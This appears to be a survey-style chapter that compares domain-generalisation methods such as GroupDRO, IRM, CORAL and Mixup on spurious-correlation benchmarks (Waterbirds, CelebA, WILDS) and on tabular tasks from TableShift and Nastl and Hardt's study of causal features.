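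A dataset can also have a spurious correlation without testing whether a method avoids it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a dataset tests this only if the correlation changes enough in the test domain to harm a model that relies on it. Otherwise, models that are more accurate on the training domains will usually be more accurate on the test domain too. They find this pattern in most current benchmarks, including many used to test robustness to spurious correlations. On such a benchmark, ERM can win because relying on the spurious feature does little harm.

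Even that pattern can hide failures on part of the test data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pattern can result from averaging over different kinds of test examples. A single shift score for a whole dataset has the same weakness, because the spurious feature may mislead the model on only some of the images.

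## Known groups in the data: Waterbirds, CelebA and the WILDS datasets

For some datasets, researchers have recorded the spurious feature of every example. They can then measure accuracy separately on the examples where that feature helps and on those where it misleads the model.

Most of these datasets test *subpopulation shift*, in which the same groups of examples appear in training and test but in different proportions. In domain generalisation, the test domain does not appear in training. Subpopulation shift suits GroupDRO because its guarantee covers every mixture of the training groups.

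### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, give the number of training images in each group:

| | Land background | Water background |
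|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of these images correctly but misclassifies every image in the two small groups. A model that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 0% for the background rule.

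The hair-colour task in CelebA has the same structure, with gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, so they are a spurious feature.

### GroupDRO and strong regularisation

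Sagawa and colleagues defined one group for each combination of label and spurious feature. They compared ERM and GroupDRO under standard training, with a weight penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, and with early stopping. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training | Dataset | ERM, average | GroupDRO, average | ERM, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
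| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under standard training, ERM and GroupDRO both fit almost every training image. GroupDRO's worst-group test accuracy was 17 points higher than ERM's on Waterbirds but no higher on CelebA. With strong regularisation, the network can no longer fit every training image, and ERM fits the small groups poorly. On Waterbirds with the strong weight penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for GroupDRO.

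Adjusting GroupDRO to put more weight on small groups raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds further, from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered its average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Sagawa and colleagues then tuned each method more widely and added a simpler competitor, balanced ERM. It minimises the ordinary loss but samples every group equally often. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | Balanced ERM | GroupDRO |
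|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, balancing alone achieves more than 85% of GroupDRO's gain over ERM. On MultiNLI, balancing does not help, possibly because it overemphasises the rarest group.

Methods that improve worst-group accuracy can also reduce precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets. On CelebA, GroupDRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM (89.0% compared with 62.6%) but a lower minimum per-class precision (61.5% compared with 76.4%). The class with the lowest precision was probably blond hair.

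### IRM, CORAL and Mixup on the same datasets

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) also tested several of these methods in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. The table combines worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50 networks from three studies.

| Method | Waterbirds (Yao) | Waterbirds (Liu, Xu) | Waterbirds (Yang) | CelebA (Yao) | CelebA (Yang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
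| ERM | 63.7% | 63.7% | 69.1% | 47.8% | 62.6% |
| Balanced ERM | 88.0% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 87.4% |
| GroupDRO | 90.6% | 87.6% | 78.6% | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| IRM | 75.6% | 67.4% | 74.5% | 77.8% | 63.0% |
| V-REx | 73.6% | – | – | 86.7% | – |
| CORAL | 79.8% | 79.4% | – | 76.9% | – |
| Mixup | 53.0% | 82.6% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 57.8% |

Some of the ERM and balanced ERM figures match those of Sagawa and colleagues exactly, so they probably don't come from new runs. The Mixup results come from different versions of the method. Yao and colleagues used one that blends examples from different domains, while Liu, Xu and colleagues combined ordinary Mixup with balanced groups.

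GroupDRO beats IRM and balanced ERM in every column, although its lead over balanced ERM is small in the two from Yang and colleagues. In the same study, ERM that gave small groups more weight in the loss, instead of sampling them more often, reached 86.9% on Waterbirds and 89.7% on CelebA, both above GroupDRO. Yang and colleagues did not tune the weight penalty, which may explain why GroupDRO reached only 78.6% on Waterbirds. The order of the other methods depends on the dataset. CORAL is clearly ahead of IRM on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, where V-REx nearly matches GroupDRO.

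### Causality or supervision?

The methods in these comparisons used different training information. GroupDRO and balanced ERM used annotations of both the label and the spurious feature for every training image, whereas plain ERM and ordinary Mixup used only the label. IRM normally uses each image's domain, but not information about which feature is spurious.

However, Yao and colleagues used the two Waterbirds backgrounds as domains, and Yang and colleagues also gave IRM labels for the spurious feature. So a lack of this information does not fully explain IRM's lower scores, which also depend on how IRM uses the labels.

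Waterbirds make up 1.6% of the training images with land backgrounds and 85% of those with water backgrounds, so a bird with an ambiguous shape is much more likely to be a waterbird when the background is water. When the backgrounds are used as domains, IRM's condition requires a given feature value to imply the same label probability in both. Even shape fails this condition unless it identifies every bird. CORAL also penalises a perfect waterbird detector, because its mean output is 0.02 on land and 0.85 on water. Balancing the classes within each background removes both problems.

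We can see how much the group labels help by giving the same method more or less information. Yao and colleagues' own method, LISA, is a form of Mixup that blends only images with the same label and different backgrounds, or with the same background and different labels. Blending a waterbird on land with one on water, for example, gives a mixed background but leaves the label unchanged, so the background becomes less useful for predicting the label.

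Yang and colleagues ran LISA and GroupDRO with and without labels for the spurious feature. Without these labels, GroupDRO treats each class as a group, and LISA's results are identical to Mixup's. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy first without the labels, then with them.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% → 69.1% | 57.6% → 62.6% | 63.2% → 63.7% |
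| GroupDRO | 73.1% → 78.6% | 68.3% → 89.0% | 61.5% → 70.6% |
| LISA | 77.5% → 88.7% | 57.8% → 86.5% | 65.8% → 73.7% |

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, some of them toxic. ERM does not train on the extra labels, so its small gains come from better model selection. The much larger gains of the other two methods must come mainly from training on the labels.

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low made the comparison fairer by giving every method the same training domains. In one version, each of the four groups was its own domain. In the other, both domains contained all four groups, but the second had twice as many images from the small groups as the first. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

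| Method | Waterbirds, two mixed domains | Waterbirds, four groups | CelebA, two mixed domains | CelebA, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 ± 0.4% | 86.7 ± 1.0% | 71.7 ± 2.9% | 88.1 ± 1.2% |
| Mixup | 79.8 ± 0.9% | 88.0 ± 0.4% | 71.1 ± 1.2% | 86.9 ± 0.5% |
| GroupDRO | 82.6 ± 0.4% | 84.9 ± 0.7% | 71.9 ± 2.0% | 87.6 ± 0.4% |
| IRM | 78.5 ± 0.8% | 87.0 ± 1.4% | 75.4 ± 4.3% | 88.0 ± 0.4% |
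| V-REx | 78.3 ± 0.3% | 87.4 ± 0.6% | 73.9 ± 0.7% | 89.3 ± 0.7% |

With the four groups as domains, no two methods differ by more than 3.1 points on either dataset. On CelebA, using these domains improves every method by 12 to 17 points. GroupDRO's large lead in the earlier comparisons was therefore mostly due to supervision. But Qiao and Low's GroupDRO scored well below Sagawa and colleagues' 91.4% on Waterbirds, and Qiao and Low acknowledge that their hyperparameter search may have been too narrow.

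The two mixed domains give a better test of the causal methods, because no method is given information about which feature is spurious. IRM and V-REx are about three points behind ERM on Waterbirds, well outside the error bars. They are ahead of ERM on CelebA, but the error bars there are too large to support a clear conclusion.

Group labels can also help with model selection. Sagawa and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, as did Qiao and Low. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. Yang and colleagues found that selecting by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points compared with oracle selection, while selecting by overall accuracy lowered it by 10.2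 points.

### WILDS

Waterbirds is artificial, since its creators chose how often each bird appears on each background. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. Five test on new domains, one tests subpopulation shift, and four combine the two. In FMoW, one of the four, the test satellite images come from later years than the training images, and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate.

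Koh and colleagues chose hyperparameters on a separate validation set with its own distribution shift. The datasets use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row. Higher scores are better, and standard deviations are in brackets.

| Dataset and domains | Shift | ERM | IRM | CORAL | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (camera traps) | New domains | 31.0 (1.3) | 15.1 (4.9) | 32.8 (0.1) | 23.9 (2.1) |
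| Camelyon17 (hospitals) | New domains | 70.3 (6.4) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| RxRx1 (batches of cell experiments) | New domains | 29.9 (0.4) | 8.2 (1.1) | 28.4 (0.3) | 23.0 (0.3) |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecular scaffolds) | New domains | 27.2 (0.3) | 15.6 (0.3) | 17.9 (0.5) | 22.4 (0.6) |
| GlobalWheat (places and times) | New domains | 51.2 (1.8) | – | – | 47.9 (2.0) |
| CivilComments (demographic groups mentioned) | Subpopulation | 56.0 (3.6) | 66.3 (2.1) | 65.6 (1.3) | 70.0 (2.0) |
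| FMoW (years and regions) | Both | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.0 (1.4) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.8 (0.8) |
| PovertyMap (countries, urban or rural) | Both | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) |
| Amazon (reviewers) | Both | 53.8 (0.8) | 52.4 (0.8) | 52.9 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) |
| Py150 (code repositories) | Both | 67.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) | 65.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) |

The two non-causal methods, CORAL and GroupDRO, usually beat IRM. CORAL scores higher than IRM on seven of the nine datasets with results for both, and GroupDRO on eight. Some of these differences are within the noise, but IRM scores much lower on iWildCam and RxRx1. Still, the non-causal methods rarely beat ERM. The only exception on new domains is CORAL's small lead on iWildCam.

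On CivilComments, all three methods clearly beat ERM. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to their implementation sampling the rarer groups more often, so these gains are not evidence that either penalty helps. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, IRM scored 63.2% on this dataset and ERM 63.7%, while sampling the groups equally gave 73.3%.

Later improvements on WILDS came largely from better pretraining and augmentation. Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained networks with each of the methods below, but left IRM out of this part of their study. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven networks. For Waterbirds this is accuracy on the worst group, and for FMoW it is accuracy on the worst region.

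| Method | Waterbirds | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with augmentation | 82.5% | 36.6% | 91.1% |
| ERM with Mixup | 83.9% | 37.0% | 90.6% |
| GroupDRO | 88.0% | 36.9% | 91.4% |
| CORAL | 82.4% | 37.1% | 90.3% |

GroupDRO has a clear advantage only on Waterbirds, where the groups identify the spurious feature. Pretraining can matter more than the choice of method. Pretraining a vision transformer on a larger version of ImageNet raised balanced ERM on Waterbirds from 76.3% to 88.5%. On Camelyon17, every method in the table averages at least 20 points above the ERM baseline in WILDS.

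### The label-noise explanation

Qiao and Low also studied why IRM and V-REx do well on Colored MNIST but rarely on real data. They argue that label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features, while the invariance penalties make the network less likely to memorise wrong labels.

The argument concerns networks large enough to fit every training example. Suppose one classifier uses the background and another uses the bird, and each memorises the images that its rule gets wrong. With the group sizes in Waterbirds, the background classifier must memorise 240 images, while the bird classifier need not memorise any if the bird always determines the label.

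If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the background classifier must memorise about 672 images and the bird classifier about 480, so the difference falls from 240 to 192. In general, the difference is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), where n is the number of training examples, γ is the share of examples whose spurious feature agrees with the true label, and η is the share of flipped labels.

Qiao and Low prove a theorem for linear classifiers with more features than examples. Gradient descent favours the classifier with the smallest weights among those that fit the data. With high probability, the spurious classifier has smaller weights than the invariant one if

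‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

Here w_inv and w_spu are the two classifiers' weights on the invariant and spurious features, and C is the average cost of memorising an example. The left side measures how much larger the weights on the invariant features must be. Noise reduces the right side, so the condition is easier to meet and ERM is more likely to learn the spurious classifier. More data has the opposite effect.

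A simulation with 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99 matched the theorem. Without noise, ERM made almost no errors on the minority groups. As Qiao and Low added noise, its error rose much more on these groups than on the majority groups. More data reduced the error.

To memorise a flipped label, a network must predict that label confidently. An IRMv1 penalty with a large λ discourages such confidence. This may also have hurt IRM's performance on DomainNet. V-REx has a similar property, but ERM, Mixup and GroupDRO have no penalty of this kind. GroupDRO only slows memorisation early in training, because it concentrates on the worst group.

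The claim about Mixup seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, in which Mixup greatly reduced memorisation of wrong labels. One possible reason is that they used very strong blending (α = 32), whereas DomainBed's default is 0.2.

Qiao and Low tested the explanation on Colored MNIST with up to 25% label noise, using test-domain data to select models. With almost no noise, ERM did about as well as the other methods. As the noise increased, IRM and V-REx did much better than ERM and Mixup, and slightly better than GroupDRO. After training four times as long with 25% noise, GroupDRO had also memorised many wrong labels, but IRM and V-REx had not.

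The original Colored MNIST also flips 25% of the labels, so noise may partly explain why IRM succeeds there. However, it colours the digits after flipping the labels, so colour predicts the labels better than shape does, even with unlimited data.

On real photographs, the advantage mostly disappeared. In the table below, the first two columns show worst-group accuracy with two mixed domains, and the last two show accuracy on new domains, averaged over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita.

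| Method | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA, 10% noise | New domains, 10% noise | New domains, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.6 ± 0.5% | 65.4 ± 1.9% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| Mixup | 61.8 ± 2.0% | 64.6 ± 1.8% | 69.1% | 64.0% |
| GroupDRO | 65.6 ± 0.8% | 61.7 ± 1.7% | 67.7% | 62.7% |
| IRM | 63.3 ± 0.5% | 62.4 ± 2.5% | 66.1% | 59.9% |
| V-REx | 66.6 ± 0.9% | 69.9 ± 2.0% | 66.3% | 61.8% |

V-REx has the highest accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, as the explanation predicts, but it leads ERM by at most about two standard errors. IRM is less accurate than ERM in every column. On new domains, Mixup does best even though it should have no resistance to noise, and IRM loses the most accuracy when the noise rises from 10% to 25%.

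Qiao and Low suggest reasons for the difference from Colored MNIST. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorise wrong labels. A spurious feature in real data may also be no easier to learn than the invariant one. Gender, for example, may be harder to recognise than hair colour, whereas colour in Colored MNIST is much easier to learn than shape.

The training domains may also be too similar for an invariance penalty to work. In the mixed version of Waterbirds, the background disagrees with the label for about 3% of images in one domain and 7% in the other. In Colored MNIST, the colour disagrees with the label for 10% of images in one domain and 20% in the other.

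## Tables of personal data: sixteen tasks with causal and non-causal features

Each column in a table of personal data is a meaningful variable, such as education or smoking history, unlike a pixel in a photograph. Researchers can therefore pick out the likely causes and test the causal argument directly, without relying on IRM or a similar method to find them.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Every task has a yes-or-no label and a test domain that differs from the training data in a known way. For example, the income models are trained on people in the United States outside New England and tested on people in New England. The models that predict deaths in hospital are trained on patients with insurance other than Medicare, the public programme that mainly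 covers older people, and tested on patients with Medicare.

The study tests whether models restricted to causal features generalise better than models that use every feature, and whether causally motivated methods such as IRM beat non-causal ones such as GroupDRO and CORAL. The answers could differ, because causal features might generalise well even if IRM fails to find them.

### Sorting the features by hand

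Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. The *arguably causal* set contains all the causal features, plus features that plausibly but not certainly affect the label and features that both affect the label and are affected by it. *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the label.

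The diabetes task shows how this works. Its models train on white respondents to a US health survey and make predictions for respondents of other races. There are 25 features:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Sex, education, marital status, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes |
| Added in the arguably causal set (13) | Body mass index, income, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking, mental health and others |
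| Anti-causal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, past stroke, heart disease, time since the last cholesterol check, health insurance |
| Other (2) | State, year of the survey |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also increase a patient's weight, so body mass index is only arguably causal. Health insurance counts as an effect because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

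The causal sets are often small, with 4 of the 23 features for income and 5 of the 7,491 features for each of two intensive care tasks. For each task and feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 methods, including several kinds of neural network and boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision trees and often work best on tables. They tried 50 hyperparameter settings per method and used training-domain validation to choose among them.

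### Causal features against all features

Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the test domain on all 16 tasks, within the error bars. Models that used the arguably causal features also did at least as well as those that used the smaller causal set on every task, within the error bars. On seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label every time.

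Some of these results are close to ties. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. On its childhood lead task, all twelve methods they tried scored 92.0% in the test domain, the same as predicting a normal lead level for every child. On the diabetes task, the best method scored 83.3%, while predicting "no diabetes" for everyone scores 82.6%. Such tasks leave little room for one set of features to beat another. The evidence comes mainly from tasks like income, where the best method scores more than 20 points above the constant prediction.

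The causal features did not make up for their lower accuracy with a smaller *shift gap* either, which is the drop in accuracy from the training domains to the test domain. The full feature set had a significantly smaller gap than the causal set on seven tasks. The causal set had the smaller gap only for deaths in hospital, where its models predicted survival for everyone. A small gap alone does not show that a model is useful. Predicting survival for everyone is 91.5% accurate in the training domains and 87.6% accurate in the test domain, a gap of 3.9 points. A boosted-tree model in TableShift had a larger gap of 6.3 points, from 94.6% to 88.3%, but was more accurate in both domains.

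Five tasks have features that Nastl and Hardt considered anti-causal. Models trained on these features alone did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the test domain. But adding these features to the causal ones improved test-domain accuracy on all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, but it may happen because accuracy depends only on whether each person's estimated risk is above or below 50%. About 13% of the respondents in the diabetes training domain have diabetes. High blood pressure could double a person's estimated risk and still leave it well below 50%, so the prediction would remain "no diabetes". Combined with other risk factors, the same information can raise the estimate above 50% and change the prediction.

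To check whether a few misclassified features could explain the main result, Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time. They also tested 500 random subsets of features on each of 14 tasks. None clearly beat the full set, except on ASSISTments, which involves predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online tutoring system. There, every subset that did better left out the feature recording which skill the question tests. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. But the skill almost certainly affects whether the answer is correct, so the one feature worth removing was causal.

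Non-causal features were often useful across domains. Removing marital status or the survey year reduced test-domain accuracy on the income task, and removing the hospital identifier reduced it on the sepsis task. Nastl and Hardt suggest that such features carry information about economic conditions or the population a hospital serves.

### How strong the shift must be

Real shifts may be much milder than the interventions that the worst-case theorems allow, so Nastl and Hardt ran simulations where they controlled the strength of the shift. They generated 1,000 training examples from a causal model whose mechanisms were either linear equations or randomly initialised neural networks. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and the task was to predict whether the target variable was above zero. For the test data, they shifted the target, the features or the confounders (variables that affect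 several others) by between 0 and 10 units.

Using all the features gave the best test accuracy, except when the shift was strong and changed only the effects of the target. In that case, causal features did better.

The toxin example shows why. Suppose a new domain adds a constant c to the symptom, for instance because a clinic measures it with a different instrument. The ERM rule gives the symptom a weight of 15/16, so its mean squared error rises by (15c/16)², or about 0.88c². If σ² = 10, the causal rule's error stays at 10 and ERM's starts from about 0.92. The causal rule therefore becomes more accurate only when c exceeds about 3.2, more than three times the standard deviation of the symptom's own noise. If σ² = 20, c must exceed about 4.7.

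Shifts elsewhere do not favour the causal rule. Adding a constant to the toxin changes neither rule's error, because the disease and the symptom move with it. Adding c to the disease raises the causal rule's error by c² but ERM's by only c²/256, because ERM uses the symptom, which reveals most of the change. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) examines the separate question of how much causal invariance helps with limited data.

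### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the results do not contradict the causal theory because its assumptions did not hold in these tables. They examined plots in Nastl and Hardt's appendix that estimate the concept shift in each feature's relation to the label for income, public health coverage and voting, the tasks where models using all the features had the largest lead.

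Many features labelled causal had large estimated shifts. These included birthplace and race in the income task, and age, vision difficulties and cognitive difficulties in the coverage task. Many non-causal features had estimated shifts close to zero. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some features or lacked data on important confounders. They find it unsurprising that models with access to stable non-causal features did better.

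They support this with a simulation:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of features labelled non-causal, and a and b are fixed weights. The number s is 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in the test domain. Linear regression on all the features predicted better than regression on x alone when s stayed at 1, but worse when s became −1.

Suppose r is independent of x and averages zero, b·r has variance V, and the noise has variance 1. With plenty of training data, the regression on x alone has a mean squared error of s²V + 1, and the regression on all the features has an error of (s − 1)²V + 1. The regression on x alone therefore does better whenever s is below one half, so the relation between r and y has to weaken by more than half but need not reverse. However, the equation uses r to generate y, which makes r a cause in this simulation, so the result shows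 the benefit of dropping unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

The evidence from the concept-shift plots is also weaker than it looks. The plots use a measure from TableShift, which Gardner and colleagues define in three steps:

1. Train a network on the training domains.
2. Compute its internal features for examples from the training domains and the test domain.
3. Compare the means and covariances of these features between the two.

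The measure does not use labels from the test domain. If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains but the labels follow a different rule, it is zero apart from sampling noise. It can be large when only the distribution of inputs changes. Across the TableShift tasks, it has a correlation of 0.99 with Gardner and colleagues' measure of change in the inputs.

This could explain some of the large values. People in New England are more likely than other Americans to have been born there, so the distribution of birthplaces differs between regions even if birthplace has the same relation to income everywhere. In the coverage task, the domains are split by disability, so rates of vision and cognitive difficulties are bound to differ between them. Nastl and Hardt's code for individual features builds on an unpublished script, so its calculation may differ from the published definition.

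Invariant causal prediction gives more direct evidence that the assumptions failed, because it uses the labels. Nastl and Hardt ran it on six tasks. On food stamps, income, college completion and hospital readmission, it found no set of features with an invariant relation to the label, even across the training domains. For voting, it identified no causes. For unemployment, it returned a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether they had worked in the past week. The second feature is a result of unemployment rather than a cause. However, with up to 158,000 examples, the test can reject invariance because of differences too small to affect accuracy much.

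Nastl and Hardt concede much of what Machlanski and colleagues say. They write that their findings do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in tables like these. They describe their causal sets as approximations limited to the recorded features, and acknowledge that hidden confounders may affect the relations. The diabetes table, for example, contains neither age nor family history, so even a perfect sorting of its features would leave out important causes. They also note that causal effects vary between places. Smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but much less in California.

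The two papers differ mainly in their conclusions. Machlanski and colleagues criticise the study for not checking whether features were stable before labelling them causal. But checking stability in the test domain requires labels from it, and half of the tasks have too few usable training domains to check it within the training data. Nastl and Hardt conclude that advocates of causal methods should provide real datasets on which those methods succeed. If carefully sorting features based on published research does not produce a complete and stable set of causes, the theory's guarantee is correct but hard to use in practice.

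Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical problems where causal methods might help. In one, hospital records showed that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records could wrongly classify such patients as safe to treat at home. In the other, models trained on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital changed its record system in 2008. They lost little accuracy if experts first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts.

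### Causally motivated methods on eight of the tasks

Methods that compare domains need at least two training domains with enough data, which only eight of the 16 tasks provide. On those eight, Nastl and Hardt tested the causally motivated methods IRM, V-REx, IB-IRM, CausIRL and AND-Mask, which updates a weight only if the training domains largely agree on the direction of the change. The non-causal methods were GroupDRO, CORAL, MMD, Mixup and DANN, which trains features so that a second network cannot tell which domain an example comes from. Neither this study nor TableShift includes MLDG.

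None of the five causally motivated methods beat the best standard models trained on the arguably causal features on any of the eight tasks. Their accuracy was indistinguishable from that of standard models restricted to one of the two causal feature sets on five tasks each for CausIRL and AND-Mask, four for V-REx, three for IRM and two for IB-IRM. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found roughly the same causal features as the experts, or that they may predict poorly.

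This comparison does not isolate the effect of the causal penalties, because the "standard" models include boosted trees as well as GroupDRO, CORAL and the other non-causal methods. A causally motivated network could lose to boosted trees merely because trees suit tables better. Nastl and Hardt plot the accuracies for each task instead of listing them, but in TableShift, Gardner and colleagues give exact figures for seven of the methods on the same eight tasks. They tried 100 hyperparameter settings per method and also used training-domain validation.

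The table shows test-domain accuracy in per cent. "Constant" always predicts the label more common in the training domains, and "ERM" is an ordinary neural network.

| Task | Constant | ERM | GroupDRO | CORAL | MMD | DANN | Mixup | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 78.0 | 81.5 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 78.0 |
| Income | 60.2 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 69.9 | 64.0 |
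| Unemployment | 94.8 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 77.6 | 94.8 | 80.0 |
| Voting | 75.4 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| College completion | 68.9 | 84.5 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| Hospital readmission | 50.6 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 55.0 | 50.6 |
| Deaths in hospital | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
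| Length of intensive care | 54.4 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| Average | 71.2 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 70.7 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±2.5 points for college completion, at most ±1.6 for voting, and less than ±1 for the other tasks. They reflect the size of the test sets but not the variation between training runs.

The last two tasks don't show which method is better, because every network in the table predicts almost exactly as well as the constant rule. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, reached 67.4% on length of intensive care, so the data for that task contain useful information that the networks missed.

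GroupDRO is more accurate than IRM and V-REx on each of the other six tasks. CORAL beats V-REx on all six and IRM on five. The largest differences are on income and voting, where IRM is about nine points behind CORAL. Mixup's average is barely above IRM's because Mixup scores very low on unemployment. Without that task, Mixup averages 73.8% and IRM 71.0%. V-REx has a lower average than the constant rule.

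The non-causal methods therefore do better than IRM and V-REx on these tables, but not better than ERM. GroupDRO comes closest to ERM, and its only lead, 0.2 points on food stamps, is within the confidence intervals. Over the nine tasks that both completed, the ordinary ERM network averages 79.5% and GroupDRO 79.1%. Gardner and colleagues report a lower average for the network, 77.4%, but that figure appears to include ASSISTments, where the network scored only 58.3% and GroupDRO was not run because the task has hundreds of training schools.

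IRM and V-REx also did badly in the training domains, so the shift is not the main cause of their low scores. On voting, IRM's accuracy in the training domains was 80.4%, the same as the constant rule's, while ERM's was 89.2%. This is evidence that the causally motivated methods scored low because they predict poorly, rather than because they found the causal features.

It also suggests a problem with training or tuning. Nastl and Hardt tried IRM penalty weights as low as 0.1, which should bring the method close to ERM. If Gardner and colleagues searched a similar range, training-domain validation should have found settings that were at least competitive in the training domains. On unemployment, however, V-REx scored 87.3% in the training domains and Mixup 84.4%, while the constant rule scores 96.6%. An invariance penalty alone would not explain these results, because Mixup doesn't use one.

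Across the tasks and methods in TableShift, accuracy in the training domains had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy in the test domain. Training-domain accuracy and the change in the share of positive labels together explained about 99% of the variation in test accuracy. Domain generalisation methods tended to have smaller shift gaps because they were less accurate in the training domains, not because they were more accurate in the test domain. On income, for example, accuracy fell by 0.3 points from the training domains to the test domain for DANN and by 1.5 points for ERM, but ERM was slightly more accurate in both.

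The choice of model mattered more than any of the penalties. CatBoost averaged 81.6% over the eight tasks, 2.5 points more than the ordinary network. Most of this lead came from the tasks on length of intensive care and college completion.

### Ship power and weather

The pattern may not extend to tables about other subjects. Kolesnikov (2023), in *Wild-Tab*, tested ten methods on predicting numbers rather than yes-or-no labels. Two of the three datasets, one simulated and one with real measurements, cover a cargo ship's power use, and their test data come from different wind speeds and a later period. The third covers air temperature, with test data from different climates and a later period.

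For each method, Kolesnikov tried 20 hyperparameter settings three times and selected models by their error on validation data from outside the training domains. The table gives mean absolute error under the shifted conditions, so lower is better.

| Method | Ship power, simulated (kW) | Ship power, real (kW) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 932 ± 16 | 1,576 ± 133 | 1.741 ± 0.008 |
| GroupDRO | 934 ± 15 | 1,784 ± 63 | 1.734 ± 0.016 |
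| CORAL | 916 ± 8 | 1,679 ± 184 | 1.741 ± 0.005 |
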